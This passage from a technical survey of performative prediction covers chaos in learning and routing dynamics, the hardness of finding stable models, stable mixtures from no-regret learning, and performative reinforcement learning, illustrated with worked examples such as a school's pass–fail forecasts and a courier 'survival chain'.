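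Adding banks can produce cycles or chaos only if it also increases the total influence, L. When the learners are identical, n and the individual λᵢ affect the dynamics only through L, so one learner with an influence of 14 behaves just like fourteen with an influence of 1. The paper's simulations run a single learner. If n banks divide a fixed pool of customers and each has an influence of 1/n, adding another bank leaves L at 1 and doesn't change the dynamics.

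In the numerical case, the learners' models can fail to settle even if they start out different. All the learners see the same outcomes, but each also corrects for its own prediction, which brings their models together. Each round reduces the gap between two learners' log-odds by 20η times the difference in their weights. With η = 0.05, each round removes up to a quarter of the gap and never reverses it. Fourteen learners that start far apart therefore end up with nearly the same model, which still doesn't settle.

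The threshold can still be calculated when learners use different step sizes. Let cᵢ = 4.2ηᵢ. If every cᵢ is below 2, the stable point stays stable as long as the sum of λᵢcᵢ/(2 − cᵢ) over all learners is below 1. Eight learners of unit influence with a step size of 0.05 bring the sum to 0.94. A ninth with the same step size would raise it to 1.06, but a ninth with half that step size raises it only to 0.994, so all nine still settle. A single learner with a step size of 0.2 adds about as much to the sum as six learners with a step size of 0.05, so it can destabilise a group that would be stable without it.

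The proof of chaos also requires the two features to differ. If v is ½ at every L, as it would be with equal variances and no baseline, the fall in step 2 and the recovery in step 3 are equally strong and the proof fails.

Real learners estimate slopes from samples. Piliouras and Yu repeated their 100-round simulations with slopes estimated from only 10 or 100 data points per round. The runs with small steps still ended near 0.7, while the run with L = 14 stayed erratic. Noise alone would cause some irregular movement, so the L = 14 run isn't evidence of chaos by itself. Comparing it with the small-step runs is more informative, because they settled despite noisy estimates.

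### The same instability on congested roads

Exactly the same rule for p had already appeared in *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019), which studies a large population of commuters who choose between two roads, each with a delay proportional to its traffic. Every day the commuters shift towards the road that was faster the day before. Here p is the share of commuters on the first road, u is proportional to the total number of commuters, and v is the first road's share in equilibrium. When one road is too full, everyone on it has a reason to leave, and if the population is large enough, so many leave at once that the other road becomes too full.

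If the roads are identical, so that v = ½, the equilibrium loses stability at u = 8 and the commuters then alternate between two states forever. Chaos never occurs, but this case is the worst for the commuters because, as the population grows, nearly all of them take the same road on the same day and the total delay approaches twice the optimum. With any other v, a large enough population produces chaos. Chotibut and colleagues extend the results to more than two roads and to delays that grow as a polynomial of the traffic, so the results don't require two options or linear effects.

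Average behaviour gives no warning of any of this. Each round lowers the log-odds by u(p − v). Since the log-odds stay within bounds, the deviations from v must average out to zero in the long run, and the average share on each road is exactly its equilibrium share, even in chaos. The average delay is still higher, because delays grow faster than in proportion on crowded days. Relative to the optimum it is

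1 + (average of (p − v)²) / (v(1 − v))

Up to a negligible noise term, the same formula gives the learners' error in the numerical case. Their error is about 8% above the optimum with nine learners and, with fourteen, about a third above it over the first 19 rounds. This lasting excess doesn't contradict no-regret guarantees, which limit average loss only if the steps shrink over time.

Routing games also show what happens when learners differ. In a game with only two drivers, analysed in *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018), the outcomes in which each driver takes a different road attract nearby strategies, so drivers who start out differently can avoid chaos by settling on different roads. In large populations, differences between drivers don't always prevent chaos. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025)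 studies commuters who differ in both their starting habits and how fast they learn. It proves that the population settles if everyone learns slowly, and that it is chaotic if everyone learns fast enough and the roads differ. In one simulation with 999 types of commuter, the fastest learned seven times as fast as the slowest, and the share of commuters on each road still moved erratically after 20,000 rounds.

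Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) prove in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* that chaos occurs across a broad family of learning rules that includes this one. For some members of the family, a game can have a stable equilibrium and chaos at the same time. Commuters who start near the equilibrium return to it, but from some other starting points they never reach it. These rules can be harder to check, because a system's recovery from a small nudge doesn't show that it is safe.

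### Changing the step size or the learning rule

Learners can behave chaotically even if they adjust their step size as they go. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) studies commuters who take larger steps when the two roads have been about equally good on average, and smaller ones when one road has been clearly better. It proves that large populations remain chaotic if the step size stays between fixed positive limits. By the averaging argument above, the roads look equally good on average even in chaos, so the commuters take their largest steps just when they should take their smallest.

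If the population is fixed, shrinking the steps towards zero eventually restores stability, but with many commuters this can take impractically long. Chotibut and colleagues also show that shrinking the steps fails if the population keeps growing. When the step size falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, population growth in proportion to √t is enough to keep the system chaotic forever.

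Changing the rule can work better. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) found that giving less weight to older outcomes can prevent chaos, although commuters may still alternate between two states. Palaiopanos and colleagues replaced the exponential factor with a linear one, so that each agent multiplies the probability of an option by 1 − ε × cost, where ε is the agent's step size. They proved that this version converges in every congestion game with a finite number of agents, even if their step sizes differ. In one two-agent game with costs between 0 and 1, the exponential rule ends in a two-round cycle for infinitely many starting points, while the linear rule reaches equilibrium with the same step size. The linear factor must stay positive, so ε has to be smaller than 1 divided by the largest possible cost. This means commuters still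 have to take smaller steps as a road gets busier and its worst delay grows.

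## What randomising over models guarantees

The fourteen learners in the chaotic example had a stable equilibrium and would have reached it with smaller steps. In other problems, no stable model exists, or one exists but no known method finds it in a reasonable time. In both cases, a learner can still achieve a weaker kind of stability by drawing its model at random from a suitable collection.

### When a single stable model is out of reach

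Decision-makers often act on a forecast only when it crosses a cut-off. Suppose a school forecasts each pupil's chance of failing and gives extra help when the forecast is above ½. For simplicity, every pupil gets the same forecast θ, passes with the help and fails without it. If a fail counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the outcome is 0 when θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise. The school is invented, but the example is otherwise from Perdomo and colleagues.

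With squared error as the loss, the best forecast is 1 after a year of fails and 0 after a year of passes. Neither is stable, because a forecast of 1 gets everyone help, so they pass, while a forecast of 0 leads to fails. If the model is retrained on the latest data each time, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and its squared error is 1 in every round, the largest possible.

If the map has no jumps, a stable model exists under the mild conditions given earlier, but it can be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete even when the contraction factor ρ is only slightly above 1.

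PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist, but the proof that it exists gives no quick way to find it. The standard illustration is a huge network in which every point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. If a path starts at one point, it must end at another. Looking up a point's neighbours is easy, but the path may be exponentially long. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one would yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is also PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

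The proof disguises other hard problems as retraining. Let F be any continuous rule that turns one model into another, and suppose someone wants a model that F leaves unchanged. Take squared error as the loss and let the outcome be

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λF(θ)

for a small positive λ. Retraining sets the model equal to the outcome, so the stable models are exactly the ones that F leaves unchanged. When λ is small, g hardly moves anything, and ρ is at most 1 + λK, where K is the sensitivity of F. This brings ρ as close to 1 as one likes, at the price of more precision. If λ is 0.01, a model that retraining moves by 0.001 is one that F moves by 0.1. The closer ρ is to 1, the more accurate an answer has to be before finding it becomes hard. In the sharpest version, with Δ as the permitted error, the hard problems have a ρ of at most about 1 + 68Δ.

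That version needs only squared error and an outcome that is linear in θ. If the parameters could take any value, a stable model would solve a system of linear equations, as −50 does for the six learners. The problem becomes difficult when each of the d parameters must lie between 0 and 1. Each may end up at 0, at 1 or in between, which leaves 3ᵈ cases to consider.

PPAD-hardness rules out a fast method only if we assume that PPAD-hard problems have none. A second result does not need this assumption. It shows that any method that explores the map by deploying models and retraining needs, in the worst case, a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d. The difficulty is therefore not specific to repeated risk minimization.

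Finding a stable model is much easier when ρ is at most 1. Plain retraining can still fail at exactly 1, for example by cycling when the outcome is −θ. But retraining never moves a model further from a stable one, so any stable model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the deployed one. Each deployment therefore rules out the part of the remaining region closer to the deployed model, and Anagnostides and colleagues use this to find a stable model efficiently.

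### Stable mixtures and no-regret learning

A learner that randomises draws a model θ from a mixture μ, deploys it, and sees data from D(θ). The mixture is stable if no single fixed model θ′ would have had a lower average loss on the same data:

average over μ of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average over μ of Risk(θ′, D(θ)), for every θ′

The *stability gap* is the most by which any fixed model beats the mixture in this comparison.

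Choosing between forecasts of 0 and 1 with equal probability doesn't help the school. Its average loss is 1, while the best fixed forecast for the same outcomes, ½, would have a loss of 0.25, so the gap is 0.75. Choosing between 0.5 and 0.501 with equal probability works far better. A forecast of 0.5 produces a pass and 0.501 produces a fail, so the best fixed forecast is still ½, but the average loss is now about 0.2505 and the gap about 0.0005. Moving the higher forecast closer to ½ makes the gap as small as one likes, but never zero, because half the draws have to be above ½, where the loss is more than 0.25.

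Learners do not have to design such mixtures. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret = [ℓ(z₁; θ₁) + … + ℓ(z_T; θ_T)] − the lowest total any single θ achieves on z₁, …, z_T

A *no-regret algorithm* keeps its regret growing more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. This must hold for any sequence of data, even if an adversary sees each model before choosing the data for that round. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, proves that if a learner runs any deterministic no-regret algorithm with a bounded loss, the even mixture over its T models has an expected stability gap of at most Regret/T. The bound holds for any distribution map.

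The proof compares the mixture with any rival model θ′. Let aₜ be the deployed model's loss minus the rival's on the data point that arrived in round t, and let Aₜ be the average of that difference over the distribution D(θₜ). The mixture's gap against this rival is the average of the Aₜ over rounds. Each Aₜ is the sum of aₜ and a remainder, Aₜ − aₜ.

1. The aₜ add up to at most the regret, by definition, so their average is at most Regret/T.
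2. The remainders are sampling luck. The earlier data determine θₜ before zₜ arrives, and zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so each remainder has an expected value of zero whatever happened before. Probabilists call this a martingale difference sequence. A gambler in a fair game is in the same position, since no way of adjusting the bets to past results changes the expected winnings from zero.

This proof doesn't need the sensitivity ε because, unlike the proof of the contraction theorem, it never compares the data of two models. It relies entirely on the algorithm's regret bound, which holds even against an adversary and so also holds for a population that reacts to forecasts.

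The expected gap is an average over possible runs. For a guarantee about a single run, the theorem adds a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

### How fast the gap closes

Known regret bounds now imply stability guarantees. In the table, G is the size of the largest possible gradient, w is the greatest distance between two available models, and d is the number of parameters.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the gap after T rounds |
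|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient steps shrinking as 1/√t | 1.5Gw/√T |
| Strongly convex | Gradient steps shrinking as 1/t, or retraining on all past data | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |
| Squared error or log loss of a linear model, no penalty | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | proportional to d(ln T)/T |

With G, w and γ all equal to 1, reducing the guaranteed gap to 0.01 takes 22,500 rounds in the convex case and about 340 in the strongly convex case. Each round needs only one data point, so the exponentially large samples in the original analysis of retraining are unnecessary.

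Retraining on all past data differs from repeated risk minimization only in that the learner keeps the data from earlier rounds, but this greatly changes the result for the school. The best forecast for all past outcomes is their average. Starting from 0, the two procedures go as follows.

| Round | Latest data only: forecast | Loss | All past data: forecast | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
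| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.327 |

When the forecast is fitted to all past data, it is ½ in every odd round from the third on and approaches ½ from above in the even rounds. After 100 rounds the average loss is about 0.275, and no fixed forecast would have averaged a loss below 0.25 on those outcomes. The gap of 0.025 is within the theorem's limit of 0.056. The outcomes keep alternating between a year of passes and a year of fails, however little the forecast moves.

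### Reaching a stable mixture with few deployments

A website that updates its model after every click can easily make thousands of deployments, but a school can hardly change its forecasts more than once a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) ask how many deployments are necessary.

A second proof that stable mixtures exist uses a game in which one player picks a mixture of models and the other picks a rival model to beat it. The gap is the amount by which the rival beats the mixture. If the rival had to move first, the mixture player could copy it, and the gap would be zero. For convex losses, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that the mixture player does no worse by moving first, so there are mixtures whose gap is as close to zero as one likes.

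Their algorithm turns this argument into a search:

1. Deploy a model from the middle of the region still under consideration, collect a batch of data, and measure the average gradient of the loss there.
2. Discard the half of the region where, judging by that gradient, no rival can beat the deployed model on its own data. Repeat until the region is tiny. By then, no rival anywhere beats every deployed model by more than a small margin.
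3. Calculate weights for the deployed models so that no rival beats the weighted mixture by more than the target Δ. This step needs no further deployments.

With one parameter, the search is bisection. The school would deploy 0.5, see fails and discard everything below 0.5. It would then deploy 0.75, see passes and discard everything above 0.75, and so on. Its tenth forecast would be about 0.501. An even mixture of this forecast and 0.5 has a gap below 0.0005, whereas retraining on all past data had a gap of 0.025 after 100 rounds.

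In general, the search takes on the order of d ln(1/Δ) deployments, up to logarithmic factors. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case if Δ is smaller than about 1/d. Ignoring constants, a model with d = 10 parameters and a target of Δ = 0.001 needs about 70 deployments, while gradient steps on a convex loss need a million. The advantage depends on d being small. With a million parameters and a target of 0.01, the search would take about 4.6 million deployments, while gradient steps would take only 10,000 because their bound doesn't depend on d.

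If the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ρ is at most 1, the learner can stop randomising and use the average of the models in the mixture. That average is nearly stable if the mixture meets a slightly stricter condition, which the algorithm can ensure with large enough batches. This works even at ρ = 1, where the earlier guarantees for finite samples didn't hold. It doesn't work for the school, whose map is discontinuous. The average of 0.5 and 0.501 is above 0.5, so everyone passes, and retraining would then move the forecast to 0.

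The guarantee allows any distribution map but restricts the loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the outcome z always equals the deployed θ, a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is largest when the forecast is right. Every deployed model has a loss of 1. For any mixture of models, either always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would lower the average loss by at least ¼ on the same outcomes. This loss is artificial, but a neural network's loss is also non-convex in its parameters, so these results don't directly cover training one.

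### Several learners and environments with memory

The same proof works for any number of learners. Suppose each runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, and let μ be the even mixture over the T lists of models that the learners deployed together. Then switching to a fixed model would lower a learner's expected average loss on the data that μ produces by at most its own Regret/T. Learners don't need to know about each other, and the proof doesn't need the joint contraction condition of Narang and colleagues, which tightens with every added learner.

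The mixture is over whole lists, so it preserves which models were in use at the same time. Using it to describe what the learners have done requires no coordination. To keep using the mixture, though, they would all have to draw the same past round, because independent draws would combine models that were never in use together and produce data that the theorem doesn't cover.

The six diverging learners, whose outcome was 10 plus 0.2 times the sum of their predictions, show how weak this guarantee can be. The theorem requires bounded losses, so suppose predictions range from 0 to 100. If all six learners retrain on all past data, their predictions reach 100 in about 160 rounds, where the outcome is 130 and each learner's squared error is 900. This point is stable because 100 is the best available prediction of 130, but it has the highest error of any prediction the six could share. If they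 had all predicted 0, the outcome would have been 10 and each squared error would have been 100.

The proof also works with memory, when the data depend on every model deployed so far. Given the past, each data point is still a fresh draw, so the remainders still average zero. The expected average loss of the sequence is then at most Regret/T above that of any fixed model on the same data. But with memory, the result describes only the past, because redeploying an old model at random won't recreate its old data if the borrowers have changed since. The comparison also leaves out the different history that a fixed model would have caused. A bank that had always charged moderate rates might have faced far fewer defaults, but the comparison uses the defaults that the actual rates produced.

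### What the guarantee is worth

A stable mixture can be bad for everyone, because rival models are tested on data that the mixture has already produced. At the school, half of the draws leave pupils to fail. A constant forecast of 0.51 would get them all help, with an error of 0.26, barely above the mixture's. But on the mixture's data, 0.51 does slightly worse than ½, so the comparison gives the school no reason to switch. Adding a penalty to the loss when pupils fail would change nothing, as with ordinary retraining.

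Minimising performative risk wouldn't help the pupils either, because the error is lowest at exactly ½, where nobody gets help and everyone fails. Optimal models can also be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues show that in strategic classification there is probably no efficient way to find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no single label change would improve.

The guarantee applies to the mixture and doesn't cover the last model in the sequence, so a learner that relies on the guarantee must store its old models and keep drawing from them at random. In the convex example above, that means storing 22,500 models, which is another reason to prefer the search with few deployments. The random draw can also give two identical applicants different decisions, which a bank may have trouble defending to a customer or a regulator.

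The guarantee also requires people to respond to the model the learner drew, not to the mixture as a whole. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Applicants who know that a bank randomises and prepare for every model it might use would violate this requirement. Mandal also shows that the guarantee fails in some reinforcement-learning problems, where every mixture of policies leaves a gap that no amount of learning removes.

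### Why learners can still be chaotic

Piliouras and Yu proved that learners with any fixed step size can become chaotic once their total influence is large enough. This is consistent with the results on mixtures, which bound the gap by the average regret, because average regret doesn't necessarily shrink to zero when the step size is fixed.

In their numerical case, one can calculate how much regret remains. Since the deviations of the weight p from its stable value v average zero in the long run, the best fixed model in hindsight is v itself. Comparing its squared error with that of the moving models gives an average regret of

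10(1 + 2L) × average of (p − v)²

where L is the total influence. Nine learners of unit influence alternate between weights of 0.57 and 0.83, so the average squared deviation is 0.017 and the average regret stays at about 3.2 however long they run. Chotibut and colleagues found the same pattern among their commuters, whose average regret is proportional to the average squared deviation from equilibrium.

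A regret of 3.2 is only 1.4% of these learners' average loss of about 228. The loss at the stable equilibrium would be 211, so the swings add 17 to each learner's loss per round. Sticking to v would have reduced a learner's loss by only 3.2 on the same data. The rest of the increase comes from swings in the outcomes, which the regret calculation takes as given. For the fourteen chaotic learners, whose error was about a third above the optimum over the first 19 rounds, the same calculation gives a regret of roughly 3% of their average loss. Judged only by a learner's regret, such a system could easily appear to have nearly settled.

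## Agents whose policies change their environment

An agent makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next, whereas the learners discussed so far make one decision per data point, such as a forecast or a price. Perdomo and colleagues suggested treating reinforcement learning, the standard way to train such agents, as performative prediction. The agent collects data with one policy, finds the best policy for those data, and repeats the process with the new policy. Much of the theory still applies, but randomising over policies gives weaker guarantees than randomising over predictors.

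### States, rewards and transitions

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, the discount factor is 0.9 and the effective horizon h is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is an upper bound on the value of any policy.

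In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy always affects which states it visits. A performative effect also changes the environment itself, so that the same action in the same state has a different reward or different transition probabilities. A driverless car that turns left reaches a different street, but the environment still works the same way. If pedestrians learn that the car always brakes and start stepping out in front of it, the car's transition probabilities have changed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) formalizes this setting. Let V(π′ | π) be the value of policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π. As with predictors, a policy π is optimal if it maximizes V(π | π), and stable if no policy π′ has V(π′ | π) > V(π | π).

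Their one-state example shows how stable and optimal policies differ. An agent chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, so playing a more often raises the reward for b. Always playing b is stable and earns ½ per step. Playing a with probability ¼ earns an average of ½ + ε/8 per step, because occasionally playing a keeps b's reward high. Retraining would move the agent away from that policy, since b has the higher reward whenever θ is above zero.

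### Why retraining needs a penalty

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, discounting later steps. The value is linear in these frequencies. As in the earlier example without strong convexity, a tiny change in the environment can then move the best policy from one extreme to another. To prevent this, the learner subtracts a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared frequencies. The constant λ plays the part of γ. Retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

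λ > 12S^{3/2}(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)h⁴

where ε_r and ε_p limit how far the rewards and the transition probabilities move per unit of change in the occupancy measure. The contraction proof needs an extra step, because a change in transitions also changes which occupancy measures are possible. Mandal and colleagues therefore prove the contraction for the dual problem, an equivalent problem whose allowed set stays fixed.

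The threshold is very high. With ten states, a horizon of 10 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ must exceed about 197,000, although the total reward can't exceed 10. The retrained policy would spread its visits as evenly as possible, and the rewards would barely affect it. With a well-chosen λ, the reward lost relative to the best policy for the same environment is at most on the order of S^{3/2}(ε_r + Sε_p)h⁶, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 64.

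Much weaker penalties worked in the paper's simulations, where a learner steered an actor across a grid and other agents could give up some reward to override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the other agents' response was close to a hard switch between actions. With a smoother response, retraining converged once λ was large enough, and it converged faster at larger values.

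With finite data, an agent learns only about the states it visits, much as the bank learns only about the applicants it accepts. The proof therefore assumes that the deployed policy visits everything the next policy will rely on. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence results to a standard model of tasks with very many states.

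*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead uses a derivative-free method to find an optimal policy. It is the first method proved to reach the optimum in polynomial time, but the objective it optimises includes a bonus for random behaviour. The proof requires this bonus to be strong relative to the environment's response, and if the transitions respond too strongly, no bonus is large enough. The proof also requires the response to be smooth and every policy to visit every state often enough.

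### When the environment adjusts gradually

Users of a recommender system take time to adapt to a new version. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the rewards and transitions depend on the current policy and also on the previous rewards and transitions. They compare three schedules:

- The learner retrains after every deployment.
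- The learner keeps each policy for k rounds and retrains on data from the last of them.
- The learner keeps each policy for k rounds and retrains on data from all of them, taking v times as many samples from each round as from the one before.

Waiting between retrainings lets the environment settle. If the environment responds only weakly to the current policy, the proofs allow a smaller penalty with waiting than with retraining every round. Waiting also reduces the number of retrainings, although the total number of rounds may rise.

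A learner that uses data from all k rounds needs fewer samples from each. With k = 3 and v = 1.1, it needs at most 37% as many samples per round as a learner that uses only the last round. The theorem allows v = 1.1 only if the environment carries over more than about 91% of any earlier difference into the next round, so the saving is largest where change is slow. In a two-agent grid simulation with 1,000 trajectories per deployment, this schedule settled fastest, although it retrained a third as often as the first schedule. Rank and colleagues measured the distance to the average of each run's last ten occupancy measures. This shows how quickly a run settled, but not whether it settled on a stable policy.

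### Local and global stability

All these results require rewards and transitions to change smoothly with the policy. Farina and Perdomo showed that a stable mixture of predictors exists without that assumption. In 2026, Mandal studied whether the same is true of agents that draw a policy at random before each episode, and found that it depends on how stability is defined.

The global gap of a mixture is the most that any fixed rival policy would gain over it, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies produce. It is the counterpart of the stability gap for predictors. A rival's gain is the sum, over all states, of the benefit of choosing as the rival does in that state and then returning to the deployed policy, weighted by how often the rival would visit the state. The local gap uses the same benefits but weights them by how often the deployed policy visits each state. For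 a single policy, a local gap of zero means that no small change would improve it in its own environment.

Learners can make the local gap as small as they like in any environment, however abruptly it responds. In each state, the learner uses the exponential rule from Piliouras and Yu's model, multiplying each action's probability by

exp(η × how often the policy visits the state × the action's value)

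where the action's value is the expected reward from taking it and then following the deployed policy. After T rounds, the even mixture over all deployed policies has a local gap of at most

h²√(S ln A / 2T)

With ten states, four actions and a horizon of 10, the gap falls below 1 after about 69,000 rounds. The proof treats the product of visits and value as the payoff in a no-regret problem. If the learner doesn't have exact values, it must be able to start trial runs from chosen states and actions in the newly changed environment, which is easy in a simulator but hard for a car in traffic.

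### The survival chain

In Mandal's survival chain task, every mixture has a large global gap. Suppose a courier robot must pass two checkpoints, each with a left and a right lane. Only the left lanes are open in world L, and only the right lanes in world R. Choosing a closed lane ends the trip, and the courier earns rewards only after passing both checkpoints. Deploying a policy produces whichever world gives that policy the lower chance of passing both checkpoints.

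Consider an even mixture of two policies. The first goes left 51% of the time at each checkpoint and produces world R, and the second goes left 49% of the time and produces world L. Each policy gets through 24% of the time. The table compares the mixture with two modified versions of it.

| Choice | Passes in world L | Passes in world R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture as deployed | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
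| Always left at the first checkpoint, then as deployed | 49% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Always left at both | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Changing the choice at either checkpoint alone gains half a percentage point. The local gap is the sum of these two gains, and it shrinks towards zero as the two policies approach 50%. Changing both choices together gains 26 points, because the left lanes are either both open or both closed. The local gap misses this gain because it includes only the gains from changing one state at a time.

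No other mixture does much better. If a policy goes left with probabilities p and q, it passes with probability pq in world L and (1 − p)(1 − q) in world R. The product of these two numbers is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most ¼, and the environment's response leaves the policy with the smaller one. In either world, exactly one of "always left" and "always right" passes. Whatever mix of worlds a mixture produces, one of these two policies would therefore pass at least half the time there, while the mixture passes at most a quarter of the time, so the gap is at least 25 percentage points. With a horizon of 10, passing is worth 8.1, so the gap in value is at least 2. Drawing "always left" or "always right" at random does even worse, because the environment responds to each draw and the courier never passes.

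The problem remains even when closed lanes are less dangerous. With 20 checkpoints and a 10% chance that a wrong choice ends the trip, the deployed policies get through at most 36% of the time, while the better rival gets through at least 56% of the time. With a single checkpoint the problem disappears, because changing the choice there changes the whole policy, so the two gaps are equal. Predictors make one decision at a time, so they don't have this problem. Mandal credits the language model Fable 5 with generating the chain.

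### The gap that remains when transitions vary little

The global gap can still be small if the transitions never move far. Suppose that for every state and action, the probabilities of the next states stay within a total distance τ of some fixed reference, adding up the absolute differences. They may jump around freely within that range, and the rewards may change in any way. If the learner uses the exponential rule without the visit frequencies, Mandal proves that the global gap is at most

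h²√(ln A / 2T) + τh²(h − 1)

More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. When transitions barely change, a rival policy would visit each state about as often in one round as in another, so low regret in each state means low regret overall. The second term covers the remaining differences in visits. With a horizon of 10, it is 0.9 when τ = 0.001 and 9 when τ = 0.01. The largest possible gap is 10, so the guarantee rules out little when τ = 0.01.

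Mandal's main lower bound is τ(h − 1)/8, or about 0.001 for τ = 0.001. It comes from a task with one decision and K actions, where K is at least 20. Every action succeeds with probability 1/2 except a hidden one, which does slightly better if the agent plays it less than half the time and slightly worse otherwise. The bound holds only while the learner has seen at most K/(24τ²) trajectories, about 830,000 for K = 20 and the same τ. With more data, the learner could find the hidden action and, because the task has a single decision, close the gap.

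The survival chain gives the lower bound that no amount of data removes. With two checkpoints, this bound is proportional to τ², and it is about 0.000002 when τ = 0.001 and the horizon is 10. With 20 checkpoints, it rises to about 0.00006. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap to 0.9 reflects a real obstacle and how much reflects a loose proof.

### Many agents in one environment

When several agents learn together, the environment responds to all their policies at once. Mandal shows that local stability still holds in this setting without further conditions. If every agent runs the weighted exponential rule on its own values, agent i's local gap is at most h²√(S ln Aᵢ / 2T), where Aᵢ is its number of actions. The bound doesn't grow with the number of agents. As with several predictors, the guarantee applies to a mixture over whole rounds.

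Global stability is harder to reach, even in an environment with fixed rules, because the other agents' changing policies alter the transitions that each agent faces. Suppose a guard now decides which lanes to open and gains when the courier fails. The courier tosses a coin at each checkpoint, and the guard opens either both left lanes or both right lanes with equal probability. Neither can gain from a local change, but the courier could double its success rate from 25% to 50% by always going left. The game has a globally stable solution, in which both sides choose afresh at random at each checkpoint, but agents who check only for local gains may settle on policies that are not globally stable.

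Mandal recovers a global guarantee for *potential games*, in which a change to one agent's policy changes that agent's value and a single shared function by the same amount. Agents that each follow their own gradient therefore all follow the gradient of the shared function. Because deploying the policies also changes this function, a gap remains that is proportional to how strongly the function responds to the agents' policies and to √(Sn) for n agents. The proof assumes exact gradients.

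Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, had studied these games earlier. They prove that a performatively stable equilibrium exists if rewards and transitions have finite sensitivity. At such an equilibrium, an agent that moves its policy by a distance r, counting the environment's response, gains at most

r × h(ε_r + (h − 1)√S·ε_p)

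so with weak feedback the stable equilibrium is nearly a Nash equilibrium. They also analyse two learning rules. With plain gradient ascent, the agents' average incentive to deviate falls to a level set by the strength of the feedback. With natural policy gradient, which is the exponential rule without visit frequencies, their bound falls to zero as 1/√T, provided that no agent's probability of playing its best action gets too close to zero.

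That proviso matters in a simple example, which also contradicts Sahitaj and colleagues' claim that natural policy gradient eventually reaches an exact stable equilibrium. One agent plays rock–paper–scissors in an environment that plays the agent's last policy back against it. Because there is only one agent, its value serves as the potential. The only stable policy plays each action a third of the time. From any other starting point that uses all three actions, each update increases the policy's relative entropy (a standard measure of distance) from that equal mix, so the policy spirals outwards whatever the step size. The probability of the best action keeps dropping towards zero, and the 1/√T bound no longer guarantees anything.

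The experiments used two games with a discount factor of 0.99. In the first, eight agents choose among four activities that give higher rewards when more agents choose them. If more than four agents choose the same activity, everyone enters a state with a penalty of 100 and leaves it once no activity has more than two agents. To create feedback, an "influencer" overrides each agent's choice with probability α. In the second game, four agents choose routes through a five-state network. Each agent's reward is 50 when alone on a route, 15 when two share it, 5 when three do and 1 when all four do. Rewards and transitions shift with the agents' policies.

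The policies generally took more rounds to settle when feedback was stronger. At α = 0.15 in the first game, gradient ascent reached only a region of policies and may have kept oscillating inside it. Natural policy gradient usually settled faster, and adding a penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero made it faster still. In some runs, though, the penalised version settled on policies from which agents still had a large incentive to deviate, so speed is a poor guide to the quality of the result in these games.

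### Which settings resemble potential games

The theory is best suited to potential games. Agents with a common reward always form one, because the reward is the potential. For example, a warehouse fleet is a potential game if every robot's reward is the total number of parcels delivered. Drivers choosing among roads also form one if each cares only about delay and all cars contribute equally to a road's congestion.

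Competitors sometimes qualify too, as the two ride-hailing firms in the earlier pricing example do, because a price rise by either firm adds the same amount to the other's benefit from raising its own price. If one firm's demand were twice as sensitive to its rival's price as the other's, no single function could exactly match both firms' gains.

Adversarial settings usually have no potential function. Suppose a fraudster switches to a method that the bank's detector misses, the bank retrains the detector, the fraudster switches back, and the bank retrains again. Each move benefits whoever makes it, but the four moves end where they began. A potential function would have to rise at every move and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Spam filtering, network defence and much short-term trading have the same structure.

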